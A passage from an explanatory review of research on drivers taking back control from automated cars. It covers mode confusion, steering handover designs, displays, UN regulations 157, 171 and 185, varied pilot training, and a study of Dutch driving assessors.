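| 0–1.5 s | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| 1.5–3 s | 51.4 | 37.6 |
| 3–4.5 s | 55.2 | 33.0 |
| 4.5–6 s | 49.3 | 34.7 |
| 6–7.5 s | 53.2 | 46.8 |
| 7.5–9 s | 49.1 | 63.9 |

After a request, people took hold of the wheel, then eased off for several seconds before they began to steer actively. That is a good reason to keep helping them during those seconds, but it isn't evidence for intermittent help, because the experiment didn't test continuous help or no help for comparison. With faster switching, drivers also had up to 0.6 seconds less before they would have crossed a lane line.

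A gradual release could make mode confusion worse. In the first experiment, drivers rated their own share of the steering at 5.1 out of 7 on average, and the rating did not change significantly with how much the car was steering. When strong help ended after a request from the car, half of them wandered more in their lane. Maggi suggests that they had thought the car was in charge. That explanation does not fit well with their ratings, and the questionnaires included no question about which functions were on.

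Maggi proposes, for future research, a design in which the car would steer strongly for the first five seconds after a takeover request and then correct the driver only near the lane markings. This would work only when the car can still steer, so it suits a scheduled handover before a motorway exit but not a handover caused by missing lane markings. The results from driver-initiated takeovers are also a poor guide to emergencies, because taking over after finishing a game is very different from taking over after seeing a strip of tyre on the road.

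### Checking before letting go

A car can keep steering until the driver shows that they are ready to take over. Maggi's simulator required drivers to put both hands on the wheel and press a button. When people had started the takeover themselves, they held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button than when they hadn't, possibly to judge whether they were ready.

A confirmation step gives drivers another thing to get wrong, as happened with the buttons on the Swedish test track and the grip detection in TNO's BMW. A failed confirmation only delays the handover by a few seconds if the car is still driving itself, but a driver with debris four seconds ahead doesn't have that time. Steering therefore has to override the automation immediately.

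The check also covers very little of what the driver needs. The student with the laptop would have passed it while unable to reach the accelerator. Checking the seat position would have caught that, but no sensor can detect whether a driver thinks cruise control is on.

### Telling the driver what is still on

Better displays cost less than redesigning the steering, but the evidence for them is limited. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report for the German car industry's association, drew on simulator studies, a user survey and drives around Munich. It found no more mode confusion with hands-free systems than with ones that require hands on the wheel, as long as drivers had been told about the system and their role beforehand. That comparison does not show how much the information helped, and drivers in Gothenburg lost track of the mode despite a similar briefing. fka adds that misreading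 a display signal can prevent a driver from intervening successfully.

Drivers also want to know why the car is handing over. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud while using simulated conditional automation in Dutch traffic jams. Several were puzzled when a takeover request had no visible cause, and one wondered, "What am I doing wrong?" An explanation would probably have reassured them, but in Radlmayr's experiment, giving drivers the reason did not improve their performance.

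An audible alarm gets a driver's hands to the controls quickly, but it doesn't show which functions are running. One assessor described reaching for the buttons automatically when the screen turned red and beeped, despite perhaps not being fully prepared.

The motorway driver needed a message at the moment they loosened their grip. A car that can sense grip could announce then that automatic steering is off, so the driver would not have to notice an icon. False alarms would be a problem, because people often relax their grip briefly in ordinary driving and would soon learn to ignore an announcement that played each time.

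### What the United Nations rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, prohibits any other function that continuously steers or controls speed from taking over automatically when the system switches off. Emergency braking stays available, and the car may provide corrective steering that gradually fades.

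The regulation also guards against accidental overrides. Carmakers must set the steering threshold high enough to prevent them, and pressing the brake or accelerator switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. The car must show the driver whether the system is active. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

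Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that a 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes during such a manoeuvre. They also note that some carmakers have paused their conditional automation, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which it works.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers partial automation and entered into force on 22 September 2024. Under the regulation, the driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time, and the car must display the system's status. According to the introduction UNECE (2024) published with the proposal, drivers always remain responsible for control and must monitor the road and the system at all times.

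The Council of the EU listed both regulations among those that the UN's vehicle-rules forum might amend in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to let partly automated cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. More drivers would then begin an intervention with their hands off the wheel. fka found that hands-free driving did not lengthen interventions at the system's limits, as long as the car monitored where drivers were looking.

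The forum also adopted a new regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July and gave countries six months from its notification to object. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A parallel set of global rules requires virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after vehicles go on sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

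None of these rules appears to require a test of the period after takeover. Regulation 157's approval tests cover how the car keeps its lane and responds to other vehicles. Under the new global rules, the safety case must show that the automated system can perform the entire driving task. The published summaries of those rules mention no test of how steadily a person drives after taking over or what they think the car is still doing. A manufacturer could voluntarily add such a test to its safety case.

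### Practice that transfers to a surprise

Pilots and drivers can practise takeovers, but how well they do in a familiar exercise poorly predicts how well they will handle an unfamiliar emergency. Landman and colleagues tested this difference in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), after their stall experiment.

Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. For ten of them the practice was unpredictable and varied, while the other ten practised the same failures in a predictable way. The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice. All 20 then faced a surprise problem that required them to apply what they had learned, and the varied group understood and handled it better. The groups did not differ significantly in two control tests, so the advantage probably did not come from being better with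 the controls or harder to surprise.

An instructor who looked only at the practice sessions would have picked the less effective training. Varied practice also costs airlines more because it needs more scenarios and simulator time. The experiment had ten pilots in each group and one surprise scenario, so it is only modest evidence about other emergencies, and it does not establish how long the benefit lasts.

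Most of the evidence on drivers concerns repetition. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two on-road studies in which people responded faster to takeover requests over several rides. But in Maggi's first experiment, repeated encounters with a vehicle in the blind spot did not change how drivers approached the lane change. Practice can therefore help drivers reach for the wheel faster without improving what they do next.

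Simply using the automation for longer may do harm. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a study in which new users of partial automation reported more activities unrelated to driving, and less discomfort about not monitoring the car closely, as they gained experience. Their increased confidence does not show that they had become better at taking over.

A driving course could use the pilots' method by varying the reason for the takeover, the traffic and the functions that stay on. To test whether the skill transfers, the instructor would have to test drivers on a situation left out of their training. For example, drivers could practise with roadworks and debris, then face an unintended override. Comparing them with a second group that had the same number of practice runs, all in one situation, would show whether the variety mattered.

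### What driving assessors would look for

Bazilinskyy and colleagues wanted to know what a licensing authority should examine. Their eight participants train driving examiners for the Dutch licensing authority. They sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, behind a partition with a screen showing the road. A hidden driver in front drove the car. Over sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the participants received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over 43 times without being asked.

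The drivers described checking their mirrors immediately, looking for the reason for the takeover request and confirming that the mode had changed. They often took over voluntarily to keep up with traffic or because the car had left too large a gap. Most kept watching the road even though the system allowed them to look away. One attributed this to professional habit, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less.

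From these remarks, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner should assess whether a candidate looks all round the car, searches for the cause of a request, takes over early when the traffic requires it, and knows which mode is active. The list is sensible and covers what the driver knows as well as how fast they react. However, a language model sorted the transcripts into themes. Three other models produced broadly similar themes, which is evidence of consistency but doesn't prove that the list is complete.

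The study does not measure recovery. Pressing the buttons changed the display and signaled the hidden driver to drive normally, but the assessors never steered the car. No one was tested before and after training, either. An assessor's account of a good mirror check is evidence of what experts value, but a separate experiment would be needed to test whether candidates who learn to do it recover better. A Dutch driving test also lasts only about 30 minutes, too short to show whether a candidate would still be paying attention after an hour of uneventful automation.
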